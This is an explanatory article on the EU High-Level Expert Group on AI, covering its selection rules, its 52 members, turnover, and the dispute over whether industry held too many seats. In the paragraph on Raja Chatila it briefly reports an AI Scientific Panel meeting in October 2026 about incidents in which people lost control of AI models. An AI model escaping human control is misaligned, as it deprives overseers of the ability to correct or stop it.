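# The members of the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI and the dispute over its composition

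## How the Commission chose the group

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) was a panel of 52 members from companies, universities, civil society and public bodies. It advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, from June 2018 to July 2020. It wrote ethics guidelines for AI, policy recommendations and two follow-up texts. Critics objected that industry held too many seats, and the dispute has continued since the group ended.

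The group's texts had no legal force. A footnote in the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, which opened the selection in March 2018, states that they "will not bind the Commission to any specific follow up". The membership mattered because the Commission went on to use what the group wrote. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group inside the Commission, wrote in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission only rarely devotes a Communication, a formal policy statement that needs the agreement of all the commissioners, to an expert group's report. The Ethics Guidelines got one on the day they came out. On its page about the group, the Commission describes the seven requirements in the guidelines as guiding its next legislative steps on AI. Commission officials also placed the guidelines among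 the preparations for the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, according to the European Ombudsman's notes of a meeting on that proposal.

### Expert groups and their members

The Commission has around 700 active expert groups, by Smuha's count. They meet more than once and advise it on laws and policies in preparation. Their common rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation* (2016). A "formal" group needs a decision of the Commission itself. A single department can create an "informal" one if the responsible commissioner and vice-president and the Secretariat-General agree. The AI HLEG was informal and temporary, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of its entry in the official register. DG CNECT, the department that handles digital policy, set it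 up.

The 2016 rules provide for five types of member. DG CNECT planned for all of them except type D, the authorities of EU member states, which met in a separate group.

| Type | Who holds the seat | Duty | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A person in a personal capacity | Act independently and in the public interest; declare interests | Open call |
| B | A person speaking for an interest that several organisations share | Represent the shared position and no single organisation | Open call |
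| C | An organisation, such as a company, trade association, university, trade union or NGO | Name a representative and answer for that person's expertise | Open call |
| E | A public body, such as an EU agency or an international organisation | Send a civil servant or public employee, who gives the body's view | Invitation |

Types B and C also had to sign up to the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations that try to influence its policies. Under type C, for example, DG CNECT selected AlgorithmWatch, an NGO that studies automated decision-making, and Lorena Jaume-Palasí represented it in the group.

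The type letters do not reliably identify who was on the industry side. A bank and a university both counted as type C, and a business executive could apply as type A. Anyone counting industry seats has to check each member's employer and other posts.

Only type A applicants had to declare their interests. They did so on a standard form, which officials then checked, and DG CNECT could not appoint them without it. Having an interest did not disqualify anyone. If officials concluded that it might compromise a person's independence, or that others could reasonably think so, they could turn the applicant down, appoint the person with restrictions (no part in drafting or voting on certain items, for example), or move the person to type B. The European Commission exempted types B and C on the grounds that they represent "an interest which is openly declared". That is fair enough, since nobody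 expects a company's delegate to be neutral. But it leaves the mix of organisations, which the critics attacked, as the main safeguard against one-sided advice from type C members.

### The call of March 2018

DG CNECT opened the call on 9 March 2018 and kept it open until 9 April, a few days longer than the four-week minimum in the 2016 rules. The European Commission (2018) hoped to have the group in place by May. The call was for "up to 30 members" with renewable two-year terms. Members of the European Parliament and of national and regional parliaments could not apply.

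All applicants had to show competence and experience in AI or a related field. DG CNECT counted law, fundamental rights, ethics, consumer protection, philosophy, neuroscience, the arts and labour economics as relevant, along with technology and business. Type A applicants had to be free of conflicts of interest, and type B applicants had to show that they could represent a shared position. When an organisation applied, DG CNECT considered the competence, experience and seniority of its proposed representative. Everyone who would attend the group's meetings needed good English.

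DG CNECT aimed, as far as possible, for a group with strong expertise and a "balanced representation" of know-how and interests, taking into account the group's tasks and the relevance of the applications it received. It set no quotas, reserved no seats for any sector and did not define balance, so neither critics nor defenders in the later dispute can measure the group against a numerical target set by DG CNECT. The reference to applications also gave officials a possible answer to complaints about the group's makeup, since a pool dominated by companies would tend to produce a similar group.

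DG CNECT also promised to seek a balance of gender, age and geographic origin among the people it appointed as individuals (types A and B). The 2016 rules add a medium-term target of at least 40 per cent of each gender in every expert group.

On 14 June 2018 the European Commission announced in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) that it had appointed 52 experts from "nearly 500 excellent applications", roughly one applicant in ten. VentureBeat reported 30 men and 22 women, which makes the group 42 per cent women. Smuha gives 44 per cent, and both figures are above the gender target. Smuha also gives the number of countries represented as 28.

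### From 30 seats to 52

The group had 22 more members than the limit set in the call. No official explanation for the increase appears to be public. In its June announcement, the Commission called the selection "transparent and competitive" and did not mention the earlier limit.

Smuha comes closest to explaining the group's size. According to a footnote in Smuha's paper, the Commission selected 52 experts from a diverse range of backgrounds and interest groups after "careful consideration" of the criteria and of the need for balance in gender, age and origin. This is an insider's account of what officials were aiming for, but Smuha does not explain why 30 people could not have met the same aims. Smuha concedes that the size was unusual and made the work harder. The Commission's expert group on digital change in labour markets also had nine months for its work, but it had nine experts.

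In January 2022, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, answered a question from the European Parliament on the subject. He argued that the group needed a broad base of knowledge because its two main texts covered so much ground (European Commission, 2022). The Commission had wanted companies of different types and sizes from different sectors, and so "a sufficient number" of them. The wish to cover every sector may explain why the group grew, but Breton did not make that link or mention the figure of 30.

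Invitations to public bodies cannot fully explain why the final group had 50 members when the call set a ceiling of 30. DG CNECT could invite such bodies in addition to the members it chose through the call, and perhaps these did not count towards the 30. But Breton put the number of members from government agencies and public authorities at four.

The Commission's internal files may show how it chose the group. In March 2026 a researcher, Manon Sebah, asked DG CNECT for the selection committee's minutes and emails, the justifications for choosing the 52 members, their declarations of interest and the full list of applicants (*AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*). The list of applicants would show whether the group's make-up simply mirrored the pool. DG CNECT missed its extended deadline of 20 April and later sent several batches of attachments. The website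 hosting the request does not yet record whether they contain what Sebah asked for.

### Reserves and pay

DG CNECT also planned a reserve list of up to 30 suitable applicants, who could replace departing members or join sub-groups. Under the European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, DG CNECT could also use the list to replace a member who missed two meetings in a row, and reserve members had a standing invitation to the group's workshops. Bart Verheij, a board member of the Benelux AI association BNVKI, attended the first workshop as a reserve, according to BNVKI's *1st workshop EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. Breton says the Commission replaced departing members with people of a similar profile from a similar constituency "whenever possible". If so, turnover should not have changed the group's balance much.

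Members received travel and subsistence costs but no pay. The 2016 rules allow fees of up to €450 a day for type A members in exceptional cases, but DG CNECT offered none. It had told applicants to expect four to seven meetings a year. The group held nine in the nine months before it finished the Ethics Guidelines, as well as working online. A large company can spare an employee for this work more easily than a small NGO can, though no published figures show whether the time required or the lack of pay kept anyone from applying.

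### How the group took decisions

The group was to adopt its texts by consensus "as far as possible". If it came to a vote, a simple majority of the members would decide, or 27 of the 52. Members who voted against or abstained had the right to annex a document giving their reasons. The number of industry seats therefore matters practically as well as symbolically, because a bloc of 27 could have outvoted everyone else. Consensus gives more weight to small minorities, who can hold up a text by refusing to agree.

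DG CNECT kept considerable control over the group's work. The group acted at DG CNECT's request, and DG CNECT convened its meetings. DG CNECT staff served as the secretariat and drew up the agendas and minutes under the chair's responsibility. Deliberations were confidential unless a majority of members, with DG CNECT's agreement, chose to open them, but DG CNECT had to publish agendas, minutes and members' submissions.

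### The first meeting

The group first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list 44 members as present and eight as having sent apologies. Khalil Rouhana, the deputy head of DG CNECT, opened the session and later announced that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, would chair the group.

This seems inconsistent with the call, in which DG CNECT had said it would appoint a chair from among the members "upon recommendation from the group". The minutes record no recommendation, discussion or vote, and the members had not met before as a group. DG CNECT may have consulted them privately beforehand. In any case, the 2016 rules let a department appoint a chair outright, so DG CNECT was acting within its general powers even if it skipped a step promised in the call.

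Lucilla Sioli, also of DG CNECT, explained that the members would split into two working groups, one for the ethics guidelines and one for policy and investment. Rouhana asked for volunteers to lead them. DG CNECT again made the choice, and the two leaders became vice-chairs of the whole group. They were in place by the workshop of 20 September, according to the agenda in the European Commission's *First Workshop* (2018). Each working group prepared its own text, but the full group had to adopt both, and every member could comment first.

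Observers came from the Council of the EU, the European Patent Office, the OECD, the World Bank, the French data protection authority and Japan's mission to the EU, among others. They could speak if the chair allowed it, but they could not vote or help formulate the group's advice.

Members already had different priorities that day. One request was for legal protection of consumers to advance in parallel with the ethical framework. Another comment was that the strategy should focus on European competitiveness. The Commission's officials agreed with both. In the smaller discussion groups, members wanted guidelines that would lead to neither too much regulation nor too little, and some raised concerns about particular uses of AI, such as military systems. The minutes do not name the speakers, so they do not show whether the companies and the consumer bodies argued for different things.

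### Mandate and texts

The timetable in the call ended in the summer of 2019, a year before the members' terms ran out. After the group presented its first results in June 2019, the Commission gave it a one-year extension. The group produced four texts in all.

The Ethics Guidelines, which the group published on 8 April 2019, set out seven requirements that AI systems should meet to count as trustworthy. The Policy Recommendations of 26 June 2019 contain 33 proposals on investment and regulation for EU institutions and member states. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI turned the seven requirements into a checklist that organisations can use to examine their own systems. It came out on 17 July 2020, according to *High-Level Expert Group unveils new tool for responsible AI* (2020) by DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association that was a member of the group. The last text, the Sectoral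 Considerations, applied the Policy Recommendations to the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing and the Internet of Things. The group published it on 23 July 2020, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020), and the group's mandate ended that month.

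## Who the members were

The 52 people the European Commission appointed included the chairman of a packaging company, a robotics professor, a trade union official and one of the engineers who built Skype. *europa.eu AI* (2018), a blog's copy of the Commission's member page as it stood in July 2018, lists their names and job titles. The names match those in the Commission's minutes of the first meeting.

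The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, ends with a list of the group's members and their affiliations. Some members had changed jobs by then, so the table gives both the affiliation in that list and the post each person held when appointed. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Raoul Mallart and Reinhard Stolle had already left the group, so their details come only from the Commission's page.

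### The original 52

| Sector | Member | Affiliation | Post on appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Pekka Ala-Pietilä | Huhtamaki, Sanoma, AI Finland | Chairman of the boards of Huhtamaki, Sanoma and Netcompany |
| Company | Urs Bergmann | Zalando | Research lead |
| Company | Loubna Bouarfa | OKRA | Machine learning expert |
| Company | Jean-François Gagné | Element AI | Chief executive |
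| Company | Mari-Noëlle Jégo-Laveissière | Orange | Deputy chief executive |
| Company | Leo Kärkkäinen | Nokia Bell Labs | Leader of the deep learning group |
| Company | Raoul Mallart | Sigfox | Chief technology officer |
| Company | Ieva Martinkenaite | Telenor | Vice-president |
| Company | Markus Noga | SAP | Senior vice-president, machine learning |
| Company | Christoph Peylo | Bosch | Head of the Bosch Center for AI |
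| Company | Francesca Rossi | IBM | Researcher |
| Company | Saskia Steinacker | Bayer | Head of digital excellence |
| Company | Reinhard Stolle | BMW | Vice-president, AI and machine learning |
| Company | Thierry Tingaud | STMicroelectronics | President, France |
| Company | Jakob Uszkoreit | Google | AI researcher |
| Company | Cécile Wendling | AXA | Head of foresight |
| Business association | Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl | DIGITALEUROPE | Director general |
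| Business association | Pierre Lucas | Orgalime (technology industries) | Manager |
| Business association | Iris Plöger | Federation of German Industries (BDI) | Executive board member |
| Business association | Cristina San José | European Banking Federation | Chief data strategist, Santander |
| Business association | George Sharkov | European DIGITAL SME Alliance | Cyber expert |
| Investor or consultant | Stefano Quintarelli | Garden Ventures | Chairman of the steering committee, Agency for Digital Italy |
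| Investor or consultant | Françoise Soulié Fogelman | Independent | Consultant in data mining and AI |
| Investor or consultant | Jaan Tallinn | Ambient Sound Investment | Founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa |
| Academia and research | Wilhelm Bauer | Fraunhofer | Director, Institute for Industrial Engineering |
| Academia and research | Mária Bieliková | Slovak University of Technology | Professor of program and information systems |
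| Academia and research | Nozha Boujemaa | Inria | Director of research |
| Academia and research | Raja Chatila | Sorbonne University, IEEE ethics initiative | Professor of robotics, AI and ethics |
| Academia and research | Mark Coeckelbergh | University of Vienna | Professor of philosophy of media and technology |
| Academia and research | Virginia Dignum | Umeå University | Associate professor, TU Delft |
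| Academia and research | Luciano Floridi | University of Oxford | Professor of philosophy and ethics of information |
| Academia and research | Sami Haddadin | Munich School of Robotics and Machine Intelligence | Director |
| Academia and research | Fredrik Heintz | Linköping University | Associate professor of computer science |
| Academia and research | Eric Hilgendorf | University of Würzburg | Professor of criminal law |
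| Academia and research | Sabine Köszegi | TU Wien | Professor of labour science |
| Academia and research | Thomas Metzinger | University of Mainz, European University Association | Professor of theoretical philosophy |
| Academia and research | Barry O'Sullivan | University College Cork | Chair of constraint programming |
| Academia and research | Nicolas Petit | University of Liège | Professor of law |
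| Academia and research | Andrea Renda | CEPS, College of Europe | Senior research fellow, CEPS |
| Academia and research | Philipp Slusallek | German Research Centre for AI (DFKI) | Scientific director |
| Academia and research | Aimee van Wynsberghe | TU Delft | Assistant professor in ethics and technology |
| Academia and research | Karen Yeung | University of Birmingham | Professorial fellow in law, ethics and informatics |
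| Civil society | Gry Hasselbalch | DataEthics, University of Copenhagen | Researcher and data ethics adviser |
| Civil society | Fanny Hidvegi | Access Now (digital rights) | European policy manager |
| Civil society | Klaus Höckner | Austrian association for blind and visually impaired people | Board member |
| Civil society | Lorena Jaume-Palasí | AlgorithmWatch | Executive director |
| Civil society | Catelijne Muller | ALLAI Netherlands, European Economic and Social Committee | Expert and consultant on AI and society |
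| Civil society | Ursula Pachl | BEUC (consumer organisations) | Deputy director general |
| Civil society | Thiébaut Weber | ETUC (trade unions) | Confederal secretary |
| Public body | Yann Bonnet | ANSSI (French cybersecurity agency) | Former secretary general, French Digital Council |
| Public body | Joanna Goodey | EU Agency for Fundamental Rights | Head of department |
| Public body | Robert Kroplewski | Adviser to the Polish government | Solicitor |

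By this classification, 21 of the 52 members came from companies and business associations, including Ala-Pietilä, whose posts were board seats. Adding the investors and the consultant brings the total to 24. Another 18 members came from academia and research, seven from civil society and three from public bodies.

A few members could go in a different row. Quintarelli held a public post in Italy when the Commission appointed him, but six months later the group listed him under an investment firm. Muller's only affiliation on the Commission's page was the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other organisations. Hasselbalch could count as an academic. Kroplewski was a solicitor who advised a government, so he was not clearly a public official.

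San José also changed affiliation, but this did not change the number of industry members. VentureBeat named Santander among the companies in the group in June 2018, and the Commission listed San José as the bank's chief data strategist. By December the group listed her under the European Banking Federation, the banks' lobby in Brussels. Neither list includes a reason for the change.

Counting the ethicists is even harder. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists five people who work in philosophy: Coeckelbergh, Floridi, Hilgendorf, Metzinger and van Wynsberghe. The site, which covers the philosophy profession, at first left out van Wynsberghe and added her after a reader asked why members who specialised in ethics were missing. The list includes Hilgendorf, whose chair is in criminal law and legal philosophy, but omits Chatila and Yeung,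 who both had "ethics" in their job titles.

### Ten of the members

Ala-Pietilä, the chair, came from business. He chaired the boards of Huhtamaki (packaging), Sanoma (media) and Netcompany (IT services), and sat on the supervisory board of SAP, the German software company. At the first meeting, he took over from the Commission's official for the discussions of ethics and policy.

O'Sullivan was the vice-chair who coordinated the Policy Recommendations. He is a computer scientist whose professorship at Cork was in constraint programming, a branch of AI in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and the computer searches for one that satisfies them all.

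Dignum and van Wynsberghe both worked at TU Delft, which announced their appointments in *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018). Dignum worked on social AI in the faculty of technology, policy and management. She had moved to Umeå in Sweden by December, and became a rapporteur for the Ethics Guidelines. Muller, who advised on AI and its effects on society, was not a rapporteur. Dignum, van Wynsberghe and Muller also founded ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, according to ALLAI's *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day*.

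Floridi and Metzinger were the two best-known philosophers in the group. Floridi was a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi appointed to the EU Commission High-Level Expert Group* (2018). He had no drafting post on the Ethics Guidelines, but wrote about them in a *Nature Machine Intelligence* article that Smuha cites on the relation between law and ethics. Metzinger was a rapporteur, and the group listed him under the European University Association as well as his own university. He later publicly criticised the group's composition.

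Chatila taught robotics and ethics at the Sorbonne and took part in an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. He was an ordinary member of the group and still advises the Commission. The European Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel*, updated in November 2026, lists him and Heintz among the 60 experts on the panel, which advises the EU's AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models. Its make-up is very different from that of the 2018 group. Most of its experts are academics, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Industry is represented in a separate Advisory Forum.

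Rossi was an AI researcher at IBM. She had no rapporteur's post on the Ethics Guidelines, and the same goes for Renda and Tallinn.

Renda led research on regulation, innovation and the digital economy at CEPS, a Brussels think tank. He now sits on the European Steering Committee of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, alongside people from Amazon, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the BBC and several research and civil society organisations. The committee advises the Partnership on its European work, including how companies carry out the EU's code of practice for AI.

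Tallinn is hard to classify. He made his name as an engineer at Skype and Kazaa and was an early investor in DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought. He also co-founded CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies risks to human survival, so counting him only as an investor overlooks the interest in long-term risk he brought to the group. CSER had some input beyond Tallinn's seat, because two people there, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, contributed advice to the group.

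### The rapporteurs

Nine members acted as rapporteurs for the Ethics Guidelines:

- Urs Bergmann, Zalando
- Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, DIGITALEUROPE
- Virginia Dignum, Umeå University
- Jean-François Gagné, Element AI
- Thomas Metzinger, University of Mainz
- Nicolas Petit, University of Liège
- Saskia Steinacker, Bayer
- Aimee van Wynsberghe, TU Delft
- Karen Yeung, University of Birmingham

Four of the nine rapporteurs (44 per cent) came from companies and business associations, close to industry's 40 per cent share of the whole group. Academics held about a third of the seats but supplied the other five rapporteurs. The consumer organisation, trade unions, digital rights groups and public bodies supplied none, although Dignum and van Wynsberghe had a link to civil society through ALLAI.

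At least one rapporteur was responsible for a specific part of the guidelines. DIGITALEUROPE called Bonefeld-Dahl "co-rapporteur for the assessment list" in *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), its statement on the day of publication. That list, the third chapter of the guidelines, later became the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of a technology trade association, therefore helped lead the work on the part that companies were most likely to use directly.

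### Who left and who joined

The group had 51 members when it published the Ethics Guidelines in April 2019, after four of the original members had left and three people had joined.

AlgorithmWatch was the first member to leave. In a note added to its announcement, AlgorithmWatch says its membership ended in October 2018 but gives no reason. Jaume-Palasí, its representative, went on to run another non-profit, The Ethical Tech Society, according to NEXT Conference's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí*. Her move alone would not explain why AlgorithmWatch lost the seat, since it could have named another representative.

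Mallart of Sigfox and Stolle of BMW had also left by 18 December. No public explanation has been found for either departure. The draft published that day lists 51 names at the end, although its introduction still refers to "the 52 of us". The two new names were Stéphan Brunessaux of Airbus and Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers when industry bodies set technical standards.

The most senior person to leave was Boujemaa, the vice-chair who coordinated the ethics work. She still held that role in December. AuntMinnie's *Median appoints new CSO* reported that she would leave Inria, France's national computer science institute, and start in January 2019 as an executive at Median Technologies, a medical imaging company. Median's own announcement still described her as the group's vice-chair. The Ethics Guidelines give 1 February 2019 as the end of her time in that role, two months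 before they were published. She probably left because of the new job, but neither the company nor the group gave a reason.

Elisabeth Ling of RELX, a publishing and data company, joined between the December draft and the final text.

These changes fit fairly well with Breton's later account that the Commission replaced people with others from a similar constituency where it could. Industry lost BMW and Sigfox and gained Airbus and RELX. Civil society lost AlgorithmWatch and gained ANEC, though ANEC represents consumers, whom BEUC already represented in the group. Academia lost Boujemaa without a replacement. Industry therefore kept its 21 seats in a slightly smaller group.

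The European Commission put the group's final membership at 50, so at least one more seat went unfilled after April 2019.

### Gender and geography

Of the 52 people first selected, 22 were women, or 42 per cent. Smuha's paper gives 44 per cent for the same 52, which would require 23 women. Twenty-two women in a group of 50 would also make 44 per cent, so she may have used a later list. By April 2019 two women had left and two had joined, so 22 of the 51 members were women, or 43 per cent.

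The share of women varied by sector. Women held five of the seven civil society seats and three of the five business association seats, but six of the 16 company seats and six of the 18 in academia and research. Five of the nine rapporteurs were women. After Boujemaa left, the remaining chair and vice-chair were both men.

Smuha's count of 28 countries is harder to check, because neither the Commission's page nor the group's own list gives nationalities. Members' employers were based in about 18 countries, so Smuha was probably counting members' nationalities. The EU also had 28 member states at the time, but Smuha does not claim that each of them had someone in the group.

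The group's membership leaned towards German and French employers. Twelve of the original members worked for organisations based in Germany, including SAP, Bosch, Bayer and BMW, and seven worked for French organisations or the French arm of a larger company. Three worked for North American companies (Google, IBM and Canada's Element AI). The 18 academics and researchers worked in nine countries, and only one, Bieliková in Bratislava, was in a country that had joined the EU in 2004 or later. DG CNECT had promised to seek geographic balance, but not among the representatives whom companies, universities and other organisations chose themselves.

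## Whether industry had too many seats

Two of the group's members, Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC and Thiébaut Weber of the trade union confederation ETUC, publicly objected that companies had too many seats and civil society too few. The Commission, the official who coordinated the group and the head of a technology trade association defended its composition.

### The critics' case

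When the Ethics Guidelines came out in April 2019, Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that the group's composition was "too industry-dominated" and did not adequately reflect its mandate. Their article, *No red lines*, appeared on the German news site netzpolitik.org. AlgorithmWatch, which had lost its own seat six months earlier, published the English translation.

The group's mandate partly supports Pachl. In its call for applications, the European Commission asked for guidelines on fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work, democracy, privacy, dignity, consumer protection and non-discrimination. Unions, consumer bodies and rights organisations specialise in most of these subjects. But the group also had to advise on policy and investment, where companies had more to offer.

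Pachl found it "remarkable" that the group had no academic expert on data protection, since AI depends heavily on data. Judging by job titles, she was right. Several of the academics were lawyers, but none held a post in data protection. Among the other members, Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights group Access Now and Gry Hasselbalch, who worked on data ethics, knew the field. Still, the lack of a specialist academic is hard to reconcile with DG CNECT's call, which listed privacy and data protection as relevant expertise, or with Breton's (2022) answer to the European Parliament, which named data protection among the kinds of knowledge that had made a broad group necessary.

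In EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), Weber called six civil society seats "very, very low" and the selection "not a democratic process at all", adding that "we don't even know the criteria".

Weber was wrong about the criteria, at least literally, because DG CNECT had published them in March 2018. But they only described a suitable applicant. DG CNECT gave no scores or weights, so rejected applicants could not tell from the criteria why someone else got the seat. In his answer, Breton repeated the criteria from the call and did not explain how officials had compared nearly 500 applications.

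The complaint about democracy applies to every expert group, since the Commission appoints them all. The ETUC had held a similar view for years. Statewatch's *EU expert groups dominated by corporate interest, say NGOs* reports that in 2014 the ETUC, two other union federations and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that industry dominated the Commission's expert groups. The four organisations wanted new rules on who sat in the groups, how people applied and how much the groups kept secret.

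The Commission's call described the full participation of trade unions, among others, as "essential", but the ETUC was the only union body among the original 52 members. EUobserver reported that the confederation struggled to get in and succeeded only when one of its member unions withdrew to make room.

EUobserver also reported that internal documents showed an earlier plan with more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. This suggests that officials once thought a different mix could work. The article gives no figures from the documents, so the size of the change is unclear. It also gives no reason for the change. Officials may have changed their minds, or they may have found too few suitable civil society applicants.

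The critics also thought the group had too few ethicists. Klöver and Fanta counted four, without naming them. Daily Nous listed five philosophers, which also leaves four if Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, is excluded. But Klöver and Fanta call Virginia Dignum an ethicist, and she is not on that list. Adding her, Raja Chatila and Karen Yeung to the four would make seven, still only 13 per cent of the group.

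A Commission spokesperson told EUobserver that the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics". That is true, but it is an odd defence because the group's first task was to write ethics guidelines. Smuha gives a better one. The group had to turn principles into steps that developers could follow, which required engineers and lawyers as well as philosophers. It also started from a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a separate advisory body of academic ethicists. Ethicists therefore had more influence on the starting point than their number of seats suggests.

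### The case for so many companies

Breton argued that the Commission needed companies of many sectors and sizes. The 15 companies in the group in April 2019 came from a wide range of sectors and included Airbus, the insurer AXA, the drug maker Bayer, the online retailer Zalando, the publisher RELX and the chip maker STMicroelectronics. They varied less in size, as 13 were large and two, Element AI and OKRA, were start-ups, although the European DIGITAL SME Alliance also represented small firms in the group.

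The Commission applied this argument inconsistently, to industry but not to civil society. If an insurer cannot speak for an aircraft maker, a consumer organisation cannot speak for patients, children or ethnic minorities. The group included several organisations for consumers, one for workers and one for blind and visually impaired people, but none for children or ethnic minorities. Covering the people affected by AI as thoroughly as the industries that use it would have taken many more civil society seats.

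Smuha argues that companies belonged in the group because they would have to put voluntary guidelines into practice. This is a good reason to include them, since a company can ignore advice that is not binding and is more likely to do so if the advice is unworkable. But it does not establish how many companies the group needed. Three or four might have been enough to spot an impractical requirement.

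The argument also works for only one of the two main texts, although the Commission used the same members for both. The Ethics Guidelines were for people and organisations that develop or use AI, but the Policy Recommendations included advice on new binding rules. In giving that advice, the companies were telling lawmakers how to regulate companies, so the case for giving them seats was much weaker.

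Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, a former IBM executive, praised the guidelines as the work of "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group" in DIGITALEUROPE's statement of 8 April 2019. The group was diverse, as its roster shows, but Pachl and Weber were complaining about balance, and a diverse group can still have most of its seats filled by people from one background.

### Counting the industry side

The group's April 2019 list has 51 names. Fifteen came from individual companies and five from business associations. Four more had other business ties: the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on company boards; the investors Jaan Tallinn and Stefano Quintarelli; and the consultant Françoise Soulié Fogelman. The table compares these totals with the published counts.

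| Count | Who counts as industry | Industry seats | Group size | Industry share | Civil society seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 list | Companies only | 15 | 51 | 29% | 7 |
| April 2019 list | Companies and associations | 20 | 51 | 39% | 7 |
| April 2019 list | The same, plus the chair, investors and consultant | 24 | 51 | 47% | 7 |
| Klöver and Fanta | Companies and lobby groups | 26 | 52 | 50% | 10 |
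| EUobserver | "Business interests" | 26 | 56 | 46% | 6 |
| Breton, for the Commission | "Industry" | 23 | 50 | 46% | 6 |

Counting Ala-Pietilä as a company member would raise the first two totals to 16 and 21.

EUobserver's total of 56 is larger than the group ever was at one time. The article names both BMW and Airbus as members, but BMW had left by the time Airbus first appeared on a list. EUobserver probably counted everyone who had ever held a seat. The original list and the April 2019 list together contain 55 people, 26 of whom were on the industry side by the broadest definition. EUobserver's industry count is also 26, and the 56th person may have joined later.

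Klöver and Fanta's count is harder to reproduce. They found 23 people from companies and three more from lobby groups, but five business associations had seats. They may also have counted people who had left, while using 52 as the group's size. In that case the correct share would be 26 of 55, or 47 per cent.

The Commission also seems to have defined industry broadly. Companies and associations had 21 seats in April 2019, including the chair's, so the Commission's count of 23 probably includes some of the investors and consultants. A later change of members could also explain the difference.

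The critics and the Commission hardly disagree about the numbers. Industry had a little under half the seats if investors and consultants are counted. The Commission's figure for civil society matches the one Weber objected to. Klöver and Fanta's higher figure of ten covers organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and probably includes public bodies such as the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The seventh civil society member in the April count is Catelijne Muller, whom others may have counted under her other affiliation, the European Economic and Social Committee.

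Whether industry dominated the group depends on the comparison. Corporate Europe Observatory still described the group as dominated by industry in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023). Industry did not have a majority by any count. In April 2019, winning a ballot would have taken 26 votes, and the industry side had 24 even by the broadest definition. By the narrowest definition, the 17 academics outnumbered the companies.

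Industry had 24 seats and civil society had seven. By the Commission's own count, the ratio was 23 to six, or nearly four to one. The 15 companies alone outnumbered civil society by more than two to one. This imbalance is the strongest evidence for Pachl and Weber, because it holds under every definition.

EUobserver's headline about Big Tech is harder to defend based on the number of seats alone, because Google and IBM were the only large American technology companies with seats of their own. Most of the other companies in the group were European.

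### Companies with more than one link

A count of seats can miss that some companies had more than one link to the group. Pachl gave the example of SAP, whose employee Markus Noga was a member. SAP also belonged to DIGITALEUROPE, which Bonefeld-Dahl represented, and Ala-Pietilä sat on SAP's supervisory board. The Commission's member page, as copied in *europa.eu AI*, mentioned that board seat, but the AI HLEG's list of December 2018 did not.

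Airbus, Bosch, Google and Nokia, like SAP, each had both a seat and a trade association to speak for them. All four are on the membership list that DIGITALEUROPE (2019) attached to its statement on the guidelines. The list also includes Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, which had no seats of their own but were represented through Bonefeld-Dahl.

These links gave SAP an advantage that no consumer group or union had. SAP could make its case directly and through its trade association, DIGITALEUROPE, in a group whose chair had a duty to look after SAP's interests. But SAP did not control three votes, because DIGITALEUROPE had 66 corporate members and 40 national associations and could not simply take SAP's side. The chair, as a member of SAP's supervisory board, oversaw the company's managers and did not take instructions from them.

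Campaigners still object to board seats of this kind. In June 2026 four organisations, including Transparency International EU and Corporate Europe Observatory, asked the Commission to revoke the appointment of its AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe. According to *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), one reason was that he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a large stake in the AI market.

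### Money from technology companies

EUobserver also found that at least nine of the 27 academics and civil society representatives it counted were at institutions with funding ties to Big Tech, often worth millions of euros. The institutions included Inria, Fraunhofer, DFKI and the technical universities of Munich, Vienna and Delft.

It would be a mistake to count these nine on the industry side, which would give it 35 of 56 seats, because a large university can take money from Google without most of its professors receiving any of it. Sabine Köszegi of TU Wien, for example, told EUobserver that what Google does in practice "is not okay".

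Luciano Floridi had closer ties to technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded the Digital Ethics Lab he headed at Oxford. He declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles he published while in the group. In 2019 he joined Google's advisory council on responsible AI, which the company announced and then cancelled a week later after a public outcry. Floridi told EUobserver that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders".

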